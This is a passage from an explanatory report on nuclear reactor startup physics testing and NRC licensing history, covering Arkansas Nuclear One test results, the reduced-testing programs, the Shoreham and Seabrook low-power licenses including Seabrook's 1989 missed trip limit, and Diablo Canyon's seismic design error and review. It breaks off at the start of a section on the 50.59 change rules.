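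This may have been sound, because a more fundamental check on the calibration had passed and the extra allowance provided protection in the meantime. But the plant raised power partly to gather evidence about a criterion it had missed at lower power, and the people explaining the miss also recommended changing the criterion. An outsider would need to see the technical evaluation to judge whether the miss was resolved on technical grounds or for convenience.

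### Errors in the power reading and the prediction

The same reactor's first startup, in 1979, shows how a mismatch can lead engineers to a fault outside the core. Arkansas Power & Light's *Arkansas Nuclear One Steam Electric Station Unit Two Startup Report* (1979) describes how, at the 50 percent plateau, the staff calculated the reactor's heat output from the flow and temperature of the water and steam in the steam generators. The first four attempts were unsatisfactory, for various reasons. After the fourth, the staff found inconsistencies in the constants used to convert the feedwater instruments' readings into a flow.

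On July 4, two calculations of the power had given 49.0 and 48.1 percent of rated power. On July 12, after the correction, they gave 50.5 and 50.4 percent. A difference of one percentage point matters because the staff adjusted the reactor's power instruments to agree with the heat calculation to within 0.2 percent of rated power. An error in that calculation could have passed into every instrument calibrated against it. The staff also need to know the true power to tell whether the plant has reached a hold point.

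Another error was in the prediction. The designers had calculated the core's temperature coefficient at 50 percent power for almost fresh fuel, with a burnup (the heat produced per ton of fuel) of 50 megawatt-days per ton. By the time of the test, burnup had reached about 950. The fuel's composition changes as burnup rises.

The engineers measured the coefficient in two ways and got about −3.8 and −2.9 pcm per °F, against a prediction of −4.3. Both results met the acceptance criterion. The two methods had given essentially the same result at 20 percent power, but now they disagreed. This disagreement was the more useful clue, because the engineers might not have looked further if they had only compared each result with the prediction. The second method used the predicted worth of the central control rod, so an error in the predictions could affect the measurement. Arkansas Power & Light attributed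 the disagreement partly to the wrong burnup.

Neither case involved misloaded fuel, which is one of the main faults the power maps are meant to reveal. ISO says that comparing detectors in matching positions can expose misplaced assemblies, dropped rods and uneven coolant flow before the plant makes a complete map. In 2005, before operating the reactor, the Arkansas staff also used an underwater camera to check each assembly's identification number and orientation. At 29 percent power, the largest difference between a detector's reading and the average for its matching group was 9.1 percent, just within the 10 percent limit.

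### How far does agreement at low power reach?

Near zero power, the fuel and water are at the same temperature, and there is almost no xenon, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons. At full power, the fuel is much hotter than the water, the water warms as it rises through the core, and xenon builds up over the first few days. The designers' code also has to calculate these effects to predict how the reactor behaves at full power. Good agreement at low power supports a high-power prediction only to the extent that both depend on the same physics and the same parts of the code.

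The Arkansas core of 2005 is a good example. Engineers compared the power at its hottest point with the average for the whole core:

| Reactor power | Predicted ratio | Measured ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 1.770 | 1.783 | 0.7% |
| 65% | 1.600 | 1.645 | 2.8% |
| 100% | 1.550 | 1.707 | 10.1% |

The designers expected the ratio to fall as power increased from 65 to 100 percent, but it rose. The final result was slightly outside the plant's 10 percent limit, although Entergy also states that the core met all the criteria at that plateau. The vendor concluded that its model and the safety analyses remained valid, and the plant's safety committee agreed. The engineers could not have found the 10 percent error from the first two maps, and the reactor was already at full power when they found it.

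The temperature coefficient was also hard to extrapolate. Engineers used the measurement near zero power to estimate that the water's contribution at full power would be −16.5 pcm per °F, but their later full-power test gave −10.4. Both were well within the plant's limits of −2 and −38. The two figures may be based on different amounts of boron or xenon, so some of the gap may not be extrapolation error, but it is still a reason to repeat the test at power.

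Some properties can be measured only near full power. As power rises from zero to full, the hotter fuel and water reduce the core's reactivity. After a scram, the core cools and that reactivity returns, so the control rods have to offset it. Of the tests ISO lists, only the one above 90 percent power verifies the calculated total change in reactivity. Until that test, the case that the rods can keep the reactor shut down still relies partly on a prediction.

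The comparison may omit other effects. During the 1979 climb from 20 to 50 percent power, the Arkansas staff found unexpected temperature variations in the pipes carrying hot water from the reactor. They attributed the differing readings to uneven water temperatures, not faulty instruments. Low-power physics tests also cannot show whether higher steam flow will make equipment resonate, as later happened at some plants that raised their rated power.

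ISO limits its minimum program to cores whose expected operation falls within the historical record of the plant or its sister plants. ISO also assumes that engineers use the same accepted methods to design the core and predict the test results. If they used a better code for the predictions than for the design, they would learn little about the design code from close agreement between predictions and measurements.

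Past startups therefore substitute for some of the tests a new core would otherwise need. ISO tells plants to consider more testing when they make major changes, such as new types of fuel or neutron absorber, much higher enrichment, or an unplanned short cycle that leaves the fuel less used than expected. The American standard has the same condition, according to GlobalSpec's *Reload Startup Physics Tests for Pressurized Water Reactors*. ISO's warning has become slightly looser, since the 2018 edition referred to operation outside the plant's experience and the 2022 edition refers to operation outside the industry's experience.

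The 2005 Arkansas core was the plant's first to use zirconium diboride as a neutron absorber in the fuel. For that cycle, Entergy planned an additional measurement of the temperature coefficient when the boron concentration peaked. Entergy does not attribute the large error at the hottest point to the new absorber.

### The move to fewer tests

Plants have good reasons to want a shorter test program. According to Westinghouse's *ARWV delivers short term savings with long term opportunities*, the low-power tests usually delay the return to service after refueling and require special equipment and additional controls. The American Nuclear Society dropped the separate boron worth test from the minimum program when it revised the 1997 version of its standard.

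In January 2005 the NRC approved a larger reduction for certain plants designed by Combustion Engineering. The Startup Test Activity Reduction program lets them skip the measurements of rod worth and the temperature coefficient near zero power. Under the conditions in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notice of Availability of Model Application Concerning Technical Specification Improvement* (2007), plants can use the program only for cores that an existing database describes well, and must meet requirements for the core's design, manufacture and refueling, and for the remaining life of the control rods.

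Before raising power, the plant still measures the critical boron concentration and uses it with the predicted temperature coefficient to check that the coefficient is within its limit. It must measure the coefficient itself later, between intermediate and full power. After the equivalent of 40 days at full power, it must also verify within the equivalent of seven more that the coefficient is not too positive. Some of the direct evidence therefore comes during or after the power ascension instead of before it.

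Westinghouse has since offered a similar method for more reactor types. Its *Alternate Rod Worth Verification (ARWV)* cites more than 400 successful startups and 3,000 rod bank measurements in six countries since the mid-1990s. If thousands of measurements have agreed with the predictions, one more probably will too, and skipping it saves time. This is a strong argument that the model is accurate for familiar cores.

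The argument is weaker for one particular core, because a startup test can also reveal that someone loaded the wrong fuel or that a rod is not properly connected, even when the design is correct. ISO calls the rod worth test the only opportunity to verify that the worths match the safety analysis, because engineers cannot infer them from other operating measurements. The 2022 edition added a note that measurements below 5 percent power confirm properties that a plant cannot adequately confirm during operation at power. That edition does allow alternative methods if they confirm the same properties and have passed validation and independent review.

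The reduced program's requirements for manufacture and refueling address part of this objection. Power maps can also still catch misplaced fuel, but only later, at higher power. A plant that stops measuring rod worths no longer adds to the record that justified dropping the measurements, even though its fuel designs may continue to change.

In July 2007, the NRC asked for public comments as it prepared to add the change to its standard technical specifications. It received one set, from the task force representing plant owners. The comments concerned the wording of the documents, and none questioned whether plants should skip the tests.

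## What did low-power licenses settle at Shoreham and Seabrook?

Under the older two-step licensing process, a company could apply first for a low-power license. The license allowed it to load fuel, start the chain reaction and operate at up to 5 percent of rated power while hearings on its full-power license continued. At Shoreham and Seabrook, where state and local governments opposed the plants, even the low-power license led to years of litigation.

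### Permission for 5 percent

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, created the low-power license option in 1971 by adding section 50.57(c) to its rules, so that finished plants could reach full power sooner. It rejected proposals to make every company complete six months of low-power testing before getting a final license, as an appeal board recounts in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1990). A company could also skip the low-power license and run the same tests under its full-power license.

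A three-member licensing board had to resolve every contested issue relevant to low-power operation before authorizing a low-power license, and its decision took effect immediately. Judge Buckley explains in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1991) that a decision to allow operation above 5 percent power took effect only after the commissioners had reviewed it.

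Emergency planning outside the plant was the main issue that could wait. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC began to require plans for protecting people within about 10 miles of a reactor and food supplies within about 50. State and local governments normally write these plans, so a government that opposed a plant could refuse to take part. In July 1982, the NRC adopted section 50.47(d), which let it grant a low-power license after approving only the company's on-site emergency plan.

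The safety argument was that a reactor at 5 percent power has so few fission products and so little decay heat that an accident could release much less radioactivity and the operators would have longer to respond. The NRC had originally said that it would still check public warning systems before low-power operation. In 1988 it admitted that it had given no clear and consistent reason for this check and dropped it. Its staff had advised that prompt warnings would go far beyond what people reasonably needed, even in a worst-case accident at low power. The exemption for operation up to 5 percent was still in the regulations in August 2026, according to an unofficial copy published by CustomsMobile.

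Companies had a strong reason to start early. After Three Mile Island, when the NRC suspended licensing reviews, delay cost an estimated tens of millions of dollars a month for each finished plant. If nobody opposed the plant, the low-power license could be little more than a formality. Susquehanna's second reactor, for example, held one for only 96 days.

### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) built Shoreham, a boiling-water reactor, on the north shore of Long Island in Suffolk County, New York. In February 1983, with the plant nearly finished, the county legislature decided that the area could not be evacuated safely and refused to help prepare an evacuation plan. Governor Mario Cuomo's administration also refused to help.

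That August, the crankshaft of one of the plant's three emergency diesel generators broke during a test, and engineers found cracks in the other two. LILCO asked to begin low-power testing anyway, with a gas turbine and some mobile diesels as backup. It again argued that a reactor with so little decay heat could go without electricity for a while. The NRC ruled in 1984 that LILCO would need an exemption from the rule on emergency power. In December it allowed the company to load fuel and run the reactor at almost no power. The reactor first went critical in February 1985.

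LILCO could fix the diesels by fitting new crankshafts and testing them, but no test of the reactor could settle whether people could get off Long Island in time. On June 14, 1985, a licensing board authorized operation at up to 5 percent power, with the evacuation dispute unresolved. Cuomo and the county asked the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to stop it. The court refused on July 3, and LILCO began low-power tests that month.

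The NRC granted the full-power license in April 1989, almost four years later. In 1987 it had changed its rules so that it could judge a utility's own evacuation plan if local governments would not cooperate. But in February 1989 LILCO had agreed with the state to give up the plant in return for help with its finances. Shoreham never went above 5 percent power or entered commercial operation. In total, it produced about as much heat as it would have in two days at full power.

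Shoreham had cost about $5.5 billion. Dismantling it, which lasted until 1994, cost somewhat under $200 million more. The state authority that took over the plant also paid Philadelphia Electric about $45 million to take its 560 slightly used fuel assemblies for the Limerick plant.

A local school district and others tried to save Shoreham by petitioning the NRC to stop LILCO from dismantling the plant before an environmental review. Energy Secretary James Watkins wrote in July 1989 that his department would support an immediate order to that effect. In January 1990, a federal court dismissed one of the petitions because it saw no sign of imminent irreparable injury. Opponents of the plant had failed for much the same reason in 1985, when they tried to stop LILCO from making it radioactive.

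### The case against a partial step

In 1985, opponents argued that low-power testing would contaminate a clean plant, which could be worthwhile only if the plant went on to produce electricity. Without an evacuation plan, they said, it almost certainly never would. The 1977 environmental impact statement had assumed full-power operation, so they wanted the NRC to redo it and consider delaying the tests until emergency planning was settled.

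The NRC had considered and rejected this claim three times. It replied that there is always some chance that a plant with a low-power license will never get a full-power one, and that the outcome of lawsuits and political conflicts is especially hard to predict. If it had to redo its analysis whenever the odds changed, it might never finish. Waiting would also remove one of the main benefits of early testing, finding problems sooner. Even if it did redo the comparison of costs and benefits, it would still grant the license.

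In *Cuomo v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1985), the D.C. Circuit largely accepted these answers. The judges agreed that testing would change the plant irreversibly, but they required an injury that was "both certain and great". The opponents had described only small radiation doses to workers and a very small chance of a release. The court also doubted that the county would refuse to cooperate indefinitely. The county's chief executive had recently hinted at cooperation, although a state court had blocked his order within two weeks.

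The judges were also unconvinced by the harm LILCO said a delay would cause. The company said early tests would train its staff and reveal faults, but the court pointed out that these benefits also depended on the plant eventually running at full power, which was speculative.

The prediction that Shoreham would never run commercially proved correct, though nobody could have been sure of that in 1985. When the D.C. Circuit refused the stay, it cited an earlier ruling that completing low-power tests does not end a challenge to the license for them. But in March 1987 it held that this challenge was moot because LILCO had finished the tests, according to ELR's *Cuomo v. NRC* (1987), a summary in the *Environmental Law Reporter*. No court ever decided whether the NRC should have redone its environmental analysis, so the case shows that completing a step can leave the people who objected to it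 with nothing to ask a judge for.

Another objection to partial steps is that they increase the pressure to grant the next license, because refusing it would then waste more money. The opponents did not make this argument in their request for a stay, and the evidence from Shoreham supports it only modestly. Dismantling added less than 4 percent to what LILCO had spent on construction, so far more of the pressure came from the finished plant.

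Someone still has to pay that 4 percent, and at Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast, the NRC addressed this before low-power testing. The commissioners required reasonable assurance that the owners could pay for decommissioning if they never received a full-power license. Public Service Company of New Hampshire, which led the group of owners, had gone bankrupt in 1988, and state law prevented it from charging customers for a plant that was not yet running.

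### Seabrook waits for its first license

The owners loaded fuel into Seabrook's pressurized-water reactor in October 1986 but waited more than two and a half years for permission to start it. A licensing board approved low-power operation in March 1987. That October an appeal board overturned the decision because the licensing board had wrongly refused to hear several complaints, including one about sea creatures blocking the cooling system. The commissioners granted the license in December 1988, subject to the condition on decommissioning money and the resolution of a dispute over an emergency exercise. They let it take effect in May 1989.

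Meanwhile, a second board was hearing the dispute over evacuation. Massachusetts, whose border is a few miles from the plant, had refused to take part in planning, so the utilities wrote a plan for its towns. Opponents argued that summer crowds on nearby beaches had nowhere to shelter and could not leave quickly enough. As at Shoreham, a low-power test could not settle the dispute.

The reactor first went critical on June 13, 1989. Nine days later, a test went wrong.

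### The test of June 22, 1989

The crew wanted to show that if the pumps stopped, hot water would rise from the core and cooler water would replace it, keeping the core cool. The NRC had introduced this natural circulation test after Three Mile Island. The reactor was at 3 percent power, its highest level so far.

About seven minutes after the crew stopped the pumps, a valve that dumps steam into the condenser stuck open. It drew off more heat than the reactor was producing. The coolant cooled and shrank, and the water level fell in the pressurizer, which controls the coolant's pressure. The test procedure told the crew to trip the reactor by hand if the level went below 17 percent. The Office of the Attorney General's *Memorandum of Investigation Concerning Seabrook Low Power Testing Transient Event* (1989), from an inquiry that New Hampshire's governor requested, gives approximate times:

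| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:19 p.m. | Operators stop the coolant pumps |
| 12:27 | They notice the water level falling |
| 12:29 | The level passes 17 percent; the shift supervisor refers to "your limit" when speaking to the test director |
| 12:31 | The crew finds the open valve and closes it; the level has reached 14.5 percent |
| 12:32 | An NRC inspector tells the startup manager that the test limit requires a trip |
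| 12:34 | Inspectors tell the test director and the assistant operations manager the same thing |
| 12:36 | The supervisor orders a trip because the pressure is approaching a different limit |

The supervisor's words, "your limit", explain much of this. He knew the level had passed 17 percent but thought the number mattered only to the people collecting test data. The procedures for normal operation called for a trip only below 5 percent. He concentrated on bringing the plant back to normal, which he did competently. The test director and startup manager understood the limit was mandatory, but they deferred to him. Several senior managers in the room could have ordered a trip, but none had learned the limit beforehand.

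The test director had briefed the operators one at a time that morning, and they had last practiced the test on a simulator in 1986. Fifty-seven people were in the control room, many of them there to learn. Some of the staff later told the Office of the Attorney General that they felt "on show", which may have made them reluctant to stop the test.

The state's lawyers wrote that the 17 percent limit existed only because lower levels gave no useful data. A company engineer gave a better reason in a memo a week after the test, which Hodges (1989) passed on to an NRC colleague in *Activities for the Week of 6/27/89*. At 17 percent, automatic controls switch off the pressurizer's heaters and close the line that normally lets coolant out for treatment, so the operators lose much of their ability to control the pressure. The limit was there to stop the test before the plant reached that condition.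 The supervisor eventually tripped the reactor because the pressure was climbing. If he had known the reason for the limit, he might have treated it as one he would have set himself.

The stuck valve was also avoidable. It had passed a preoperational test in November 1985. But according to a company evaluation that Hodges included, the staff knew before the June test that the valve was not operational, because a work order to test it at working temperature and pressure was still open. The crew used it anyway. The part that moved the valve was out of line with the stem, and each use made the valve bind more tightly. A second valve in the same group of three had also seized, and the third was starting to bind.

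### How the NRC responded

Nobody was in danger, and nothing that mattered to safety was damaged. The NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1989), written that day, did not mention the missed level limit, although three NRC officials had watched the test. The agency became much more worried that evening, when the company's managers defended the operators and talked about preparing to restart while they were still investigating. The managers had already promised not to restart without the NRC's agreement. The state's lawyers blamed both sides for the misunderstanding, since the NRC had not said clearly what it expected.

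On June 23, the NRC sent the company a confirmatory action letter, which recorded the company's agreement to investigate, fix whatever was necessary and restart only after the NRC's regional administrator agreed. In July the company removed the vice president in charge of the plant. In October the NRC proposed a $50,000 fine for the failure to trip the reactor promptly, according to the NRC's *Notification of Significant Enforcement Action* (1989). The company's plan eventually grew to 55 corrective actions. The plan made clear that operators must follow test procedures except to protect people or prevent serious damage, and it combined the training of the startup and operating staff. The regional administrator allowed a restart on January 9, 1990, 200 days after the letter.

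This gave the NRC a real, though unplanned, hold point at 3 percent power. The agency had more control over it than over the later holds at Vogtle, where the company only had to send notices. But the letter was an agreement between the company and the agency, and outsiders had no say in it. Lawyers for the plant's opponents were still questioning the operators' readiness that February, pointing out that three of twelve candidates had failed a recent licensing examination.

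### The test and the full-power license

Seabrook's opponents, led by the Massachusetts attorney general, wanted the full-power hearing to consider the failed test. The licensing board had closed the record on June 30, eight days after the test, and refused to reopen it because the opponents had not raised a significant safety issue or shown that the evidence would probably change the result.

The NRC's appeal board upheld this in October 1990 and went further, holding that low-power results are not "material" to whether a plant should get a full-power license. A company does not have to finish the low-power tests, or even start them, before it receives that license. The board treated problems during testing as a question of whether the company was complying with its existing license, though it admitted that the opposite view had "a certain surface appeal". The NRC's inspectors could keep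 the reactor shut down over a bad test, but opponents had no right to argue in the full-power hearing that the test counted against the plant.

The NRC issued Seabrook's full-power license on March 15, 1990, and the plant entered commercial operation that August. The early test probably saved the owners time, because the 200 days of repairs and retraining passed while they were waiting for the decision on evacuation. If they had waited for the full-power license to run the test, the same delay would have started in the spring of 1990, when everything else was ready.

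The low-power licenses seem to have done little to make the final decision easier or harder at either plant. That decision depended mostly on evacuation planning, which the NRC could postpone because it mattered so little at 5 percent power. The tests could not provide the missing evidence about evacuation. They did show whether the plant and its staff were ready, which was useful at Seabrook, but Shoreham's owners gave up their plant even though the NRC was prepared to let them run it.

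The argument about pressure is more convincing once a plant is running at full power. In 1991, Buckley and two other judges found that the NRC had not adequately explained why it refused a hearing on weaknesses in Seabrook's 1988 emergency exercise. The issue dated back to the low-power license, but by the time of the ruling the plant was in commercial operation. The court told the NRC to explain its refusal but let the reactor keep running, because it did not want to impose "an immensely disruptive interim status quo".

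## What if the design behind the criteria is wrong?

At Diablo Canyon, on the California coast, the problem was in the plant's own design, whereas the disputes over low-power licenses at Shoreham and Seabrook were mostly about evacuation. On September 22, 1981, the NRC licensed Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) to load fuel into the first of the plant's two pressurized-water reactors and run that reactor at up to 5 percent of rated power. Six days later, PG&E reported that its analysis of how an earthquake would shake part of the reactor had relied on a drawing of the other reactor.

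The plant had passed its reviews. The Joint Intervenors, a group of local opponents in the licensing case, later pointed out that a licensing board had approved PG&E's quality assurance program that July. Comparing the finished plant with its design, as ITAAC do, would not have exposed the error either.

### Designing for a second earthquake

PG&E received its construction permit in April 1968, two years before federal regulators issued detailed rules on quality assurance. In 1971, with construction under way, two petroleum geologists, Hoskins and Griffiths, described a large fault a few miles offshore, now known as the Hosgri fault. PG&E eventually had to show that the plant could withstand a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on that fault, and engineers re-examined the seismic design in the late 1970s.

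Seismic design is a chain of calculations. Engineers assume a movement of the ground and calculate how strongly each floor of a building would shake at each frequency. The curve for each floor is called a floor response spectrum. Other engineers use it to check the pipes and equipment attached there, since a pipe shakes hardest if it naturally vibrates at a frequency where the curve is high. If someone picks the curve for the wrong spot, the pipe's support can be too weak even if all the later arithmetic is right.

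The error was in the seismic analysis of equipment, piping and supports in Unit 1's annulus, a ring-shaped steel structure inside the containment. Unit 2 is a mirror image of Unit 1. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report related to the operation of Diablo Canyon* (1983), the analysis used an arrangement drawing of Unit 2.

### How the error got through

PG&E's seismic consultant was URS/John A. Blume & Associates, a San Francisco engineering firm. The NRC's *Order Suspending License* (1981) and the NRC's *Special Investigation* (1982) describe weak controls on both sides of the consultant's work. They suggest how a wrong drawing could travel through the whole chain:

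1. PG&E did not effectively review the design information it gave Blume, and much of its work under the contract was informal.
2. Blume's engineers calculated from what they had. A colleague who checked the calculation against the drawing would have found that they agreed.
3. PG&E did not effectively review the results it got back, or control which of its own design groups received them.
4. Those groups designed supports and checked equipment on the assumption that the results were sound.

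Quality assurance of this kind can catch an engineer who departs from the drawing, but to catch this error, somebody had to check which reactor the drawing showed. PG&E did not even apply the federal quality rules to its safety-related service contractors until late 1977 or early 1978. When auditors later examined PG&E and nine of its design contractors, they found that five of the ten had no quality assurance manual or had not used it for this work, and only three had carried out an acceptable program. PG&E disputed the audit in a letter to the NRC, saying its controls had been consistent with its regulatory commitments.

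A junior analyst at PG&E found the reversed diagrams while the company was answering a special request from the NRC for information, according to The Press' *More flaws in new N-plant* (1981). On September 27, the plant superintendent warned the NRC's resident inspector, and the company postponed loading fuel. The Christian Science Monitor's *US panel spots key errors in A-plant's quake safety* (1981) reported that NRC investigators concluded in October that PG&E's engineers had apparently also underestimated the weight of some safety equipment, so its braces might fail in a major earthquake.

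### The suspension

On November 19, 1981, the commissioners suspended the license. They wrote that they would not have issued it if they had known in September what they knew in November. Before loading fuel, PG&E would have to arrange an independent check of all the safety-related work that seismic contractors had done before June 1978. The same day, the NRC's staff set further conditions for going above 5 percent power (*Diablo Canyon Unit 1*, 1981). Reviewers would also have to check the non-seismic contracts, samples of PG&E's own design work, and samples of more recent contracts.

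Commissioner Thomas Roberts supported the checks but opposed the suspension. He noted that the reactor had no fuel in it, that PG&E had promised in writing not to load any until the NRC's staff were satisfied, and that two inspectors were at the site. He also objected to letting the plant's opponents comment on the choice of reviewers and on their plans, because he thought the NRC's own experts should judge those matters. He had a good point about the immediate danger. But PG&E's promise covered only the loading of fuel, and the commissioners had just learned that its license application contained statements about the plant's earthquake resistance that might be untrue.

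### Was the first reviewer independent?

At the end of September, PG&E had asked Robert Cloud, an engineering consultant, to look for other seismic errors. If the NRC accepted Cloud as independent, the plant might start sooner.

On November 3, NRC officials asked when they would see Cloud's report and how PG&E would handle comments on it. Bruce Norton, PG&E's outside lawyer, replied that the company did not have the report and that it "hasn't been prepared". But PG&E had already received drafts on October 21 and 26, and its staff had sent Cloud comments on them. A third draft came on November 6. The NRC received the next version on November 18 and learned about the earlier ones only after two congressmen, Morris Udall and Leon Panetta, raised the matter.

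NRC investigators took sworn testimony from 25 people. Norton said he hadn't known about the drafts. Six PG&E employees at the meeting had known, and none of them corrected him. PG&E and Cloud both said they routinely circulated drafts so that the client could catch mistakes, and nobody at the NRC had told them to do otherwise. Some of PG&E's comments would have made the report less critical of the company, but all five Cloud employees who worked on it testified that they felt no pressure to accept them.

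The commissioners voted three to two to cite PG&E for a material false statement and three to two against a fine (Chilk, *Staff Requirements*, 1982). PG&E told the NRC that it had made no material false statement in the legal sense. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky, who had wanted a fine, wrote in *Additional Views of Commissioner Gilinsky* (1982) that he objected less to the circulation of drafts than to the company's false account of its relationship with Cloud. He proposed that the NRC treat Cloud's report as PG&E's own and have someone else audit the work.

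There is a reasonable case for showing the client a draft, because the client can often spot factual mistakes that an outsider would miss. But unless the regulator can see the earlier drafts and the client's comments, it can't tell whether the reviewer corrected a mistake or was persuaded by the client to drop a criticism.

In March 1982, the NRC approved a new arrangement under Teledyne Engineering Services, which PG&E had proposed. Cloud's firm stayed on under Teledyne to check the seismic design, while R. F. Reedy audited quality assurance and Stone & Webster checked non-seismic systems. The NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, had told Congress that competence mattered most in a reviewer. He defined independence as objective technical judgment and no earlier involvement in the work under review. That definition did not rule out a reviewer that depended on the client for income. That February,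 Cloud's firm reported that Diablo Canyon had grown to about 60 to 70 percent of its recent billings.

The NRC relied on other safeguards. The reviewers had to declare possible conflicts of interest, and NRC inspectors examined the records of more than three-quarters of the reviewers at the main firms, partly through confidential interviews. The reviewers also had to record any substantive discussions with PG&E and let the NRC and the plant's opponents attend meetings on substantive matters. In June 1983, the opponents' lawyer complained about a meeting that no NRC staff had attended. The NRC concluded that PG&E's side might have presented its views improperly, but that the reviewers had not been influenced.

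### How the sample grew

The reviewers began with a sample of structures, systems and components. For each, they reviewed the drawings, specifications and calculations, and did some calculations of their own. If something did not seem to meet the license criteria, they opened a file, asked PG&E for more information, and either closed the file or classified the error. The NRC had required them to set rules in advance for enlarging the sample if they found problems.

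The reviewers soon recommended a larger seismic sample. By then PG&E had decided to review the seismic design of everything related to safety, and had brought in Bechtel, a large engineering company, to help. So the reviewers sampled PG&E's new calculations and repairs instead of the old design. On the non-seismic side, they started with emergency feedwater, control-room ventilation and part of the electrical supply. Problems there led them to check five more subjects across the plant. They also found no documents showing that PG&E had considered what a jet of steam or water from a broken pipe would do to nearby equipment inside the containment, so the company had to analyze this from the beginning.

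By June 30, 1983, the reviewers had opened 321 files:

| Result | Files |
|---|---|
| Finding: the design exceeded a license criterion or operating limit | 25 |
| Combined with a finding on a similar subject | 47 |
| Observation: a lesser error or a departure from procedure | 137 |
| Not a valid or appropriate concern | 108 |
| Not yet classified | 4 |

The problem was larger than the count of 25 findings suggests, because some findings covered the reanalysis of an entire building. PG&E strengthened the annulus and the fuel-handling and turbine buildings, reinforced or moved numerous pipe supports, and braced cable trays and equipment cabinets. The NRC's staff described the effort as "tantamount to an original design program". Stone & Webster also audited two construction contractors and found nothing that required a physical change, so the contractors appear to have properly built a design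 that needed extensive correction.

Cloud's firm opened 212 of the files, about two-thirds. It had most of the seismic work, so the number doesn't prove that it was especially strict, but a firm shielding its client would be unlikely to open so many.

PG&E could not load fuel for more than two years after it first received permission. The two reactors ended up costing about $5.5 billion, and staff at the state utility regulator argued that PG&E's customers should not pay for about $4.4 billion of that. The dispute concerned much more than the verification program, but the California Public Utilities Commission (1988) took official notice of the NRC's orders on the suspension.

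### What a second look can show

In August 1983, the NRC's staff concluded that the reviews had identified all the significant design deficiencies. That was a strong conclusion to draw from a review that relied partly on sampling, especially when the reviewers had completed work on only 7 of their 25 findings.

Take the restraints that stop a broken high-pressure pipe from whipping around. PG&E's list had about 210 calculations, and the reviewers chose 25 of them. Suppose that 22 of the 210 were wrong. The chance that a random sample of 25 would miss every one is

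(185/210) × (184/209) × … × (164/189) ≈ 0.05.

A clean sample would therefore be reasonable evidence that errors were uncommon, but a dozen or more could easily remain. Instead of choosing at random, the reviewers favored restraints in critical places and a variety of systems. Choosing this way should find more of the dangerous errors if the reviewers know where to look, but it also means that nobody can use the formula to calculate how many errors are left.

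The NRC also had Brookhaven National Laboratory build its own model of the annulus instead of reviewing PG&E's. PG&E had modeled the structure's 18 radial frames as five and left out the beams between them. Brookhaven found that those beams responded to the shaking and changed the floor response spectra, so correcting the mirror-image drawing would have put the right layout into an inadequate model. Brookhaven also found that the model for a buried diesel tank had underestimated the stresses, though its results for two further piping systems generally agreed with PG&E's. A fresh calculation takes longer than a review but is less likely to repeat the original engineer's assumptions.

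The opponents challenged the program before an NRC appeal board, which reopened the case in April 1983 and heard 39 disputed issues over 15 days that autumn. The board decided for PG&E in March 1984, with a condition on the cooling-water system, according to a letter from Palladino to Panetta in the NRC's records. The opponents had asked the board that February to consider new evidence from Charles Stokes, who had designed pipe supports at the plant, according to PG&E's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company's Answer in Opposition to Joint Intervenors' Motion* (1984). Others petitioned the NRC for an independent audit that would include the reliability of the verification programs.

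The commissioners declined to review the board's decision, though in the NRC's *Order* (1984) they expressed a reservation about the board's reasons for excluding one of the opponents' quality assurance arguments. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the full-power license that December. In 1986 the full court reheard one issue, emergency planning for an earthquake, and again ruled for the NRC.

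Meanwhile, the NRC had returned PG&E's authority in stages. The commissioners allowed fuel loading and tests before criticality in late 1983, then tests of the heated systems, then low-power operation, and finally full power in August 1984, according to an NRC decision that lists the orders. The staff had let some work remain unfinished until later stages. They accepted the incomplete analyses of pipe jets and restraints for fuel loading only, which makes sense because a cold, unpressurized reactor can't produce high-pressure jets.

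The reviewers took the assumed earthquakes as given because licensing and appeal boards had already approved them. They could show that the plant met its criteria for a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on the Hosgri fault, but not that this was the right earthquake to plan for.

The question came back when scientists identified another fault, the Shoreline, close to the plant. In 2011, PG&E concluded that a credible earthquake there would not exceed the plant's seismic design basis, according to its *Diablo Canyon Power Plant seismic safety reports*. An NRC inspector disagreed in a formal dissent, the NRC's *Diablo Canyon Seismic DPO*, arguing that the new information had put the plant outside its approved safety analysis. He wanted the reactors shut down until PG&E showed that their safety equipment could withstand the higher stresses or the NRC granted an exemption. The prevailing view among NRC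 staff was that PG&E did not first have to meet the requirements of the existing design basis in order to show that the equipment would work.

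## When may an operator change the plant without asking?

A company that runs a reactor changes it over decades, replacing equipment, rewriting procedures and redoing calculations. The NRC licensed the plant as described in its final safety analysis report (FSAR). That report is a central part of the licensing basis, the set of commitments, analyses and conditions on which the license depends. If the NRC had to approve every departure from the FSAR, its reviewers would spend much of their time on trivial changes. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations therefore lets the company decide, within limits, which changes need approval.

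### Screening and the eight questions

The company first screens each proposal to see whether it needs a full evaluation. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* covers modifications that affect a function the design relies on, how the plant performs or controls that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. It also covers tests that would run equipment outside the conditions in the FSAR.

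If a proposal needs a full evaluation, the company answers eight questions. Would the change:

1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident analyzed in the FSAR;
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction;
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an analyzed accident;
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
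5. make a new type of accident possible;
6. make possible a malfunction with a different result from those already analyzed;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains fission products;
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the FSAR describes?

If any of the eight answers is yes, the company must obtain a license amendment before it makes the change. It also needs an amendment to change the plant's technical specifications, regardless of the answers. The NRC's staff review each amendment request in detail, and members of the public can ask for a hearing. If no amendment is needed, the company can go ahead, but it must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every two years, so the NRC may learn of a change long after the company has made it.

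The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2016), the agency's internal watchdog, reports a staff estimate of about 475 screenings per reactor each year, leading to about five full evaluations. Roughly 99 percent of the screened proposals therefore never reach the eight questions.

### What counts as minimal?

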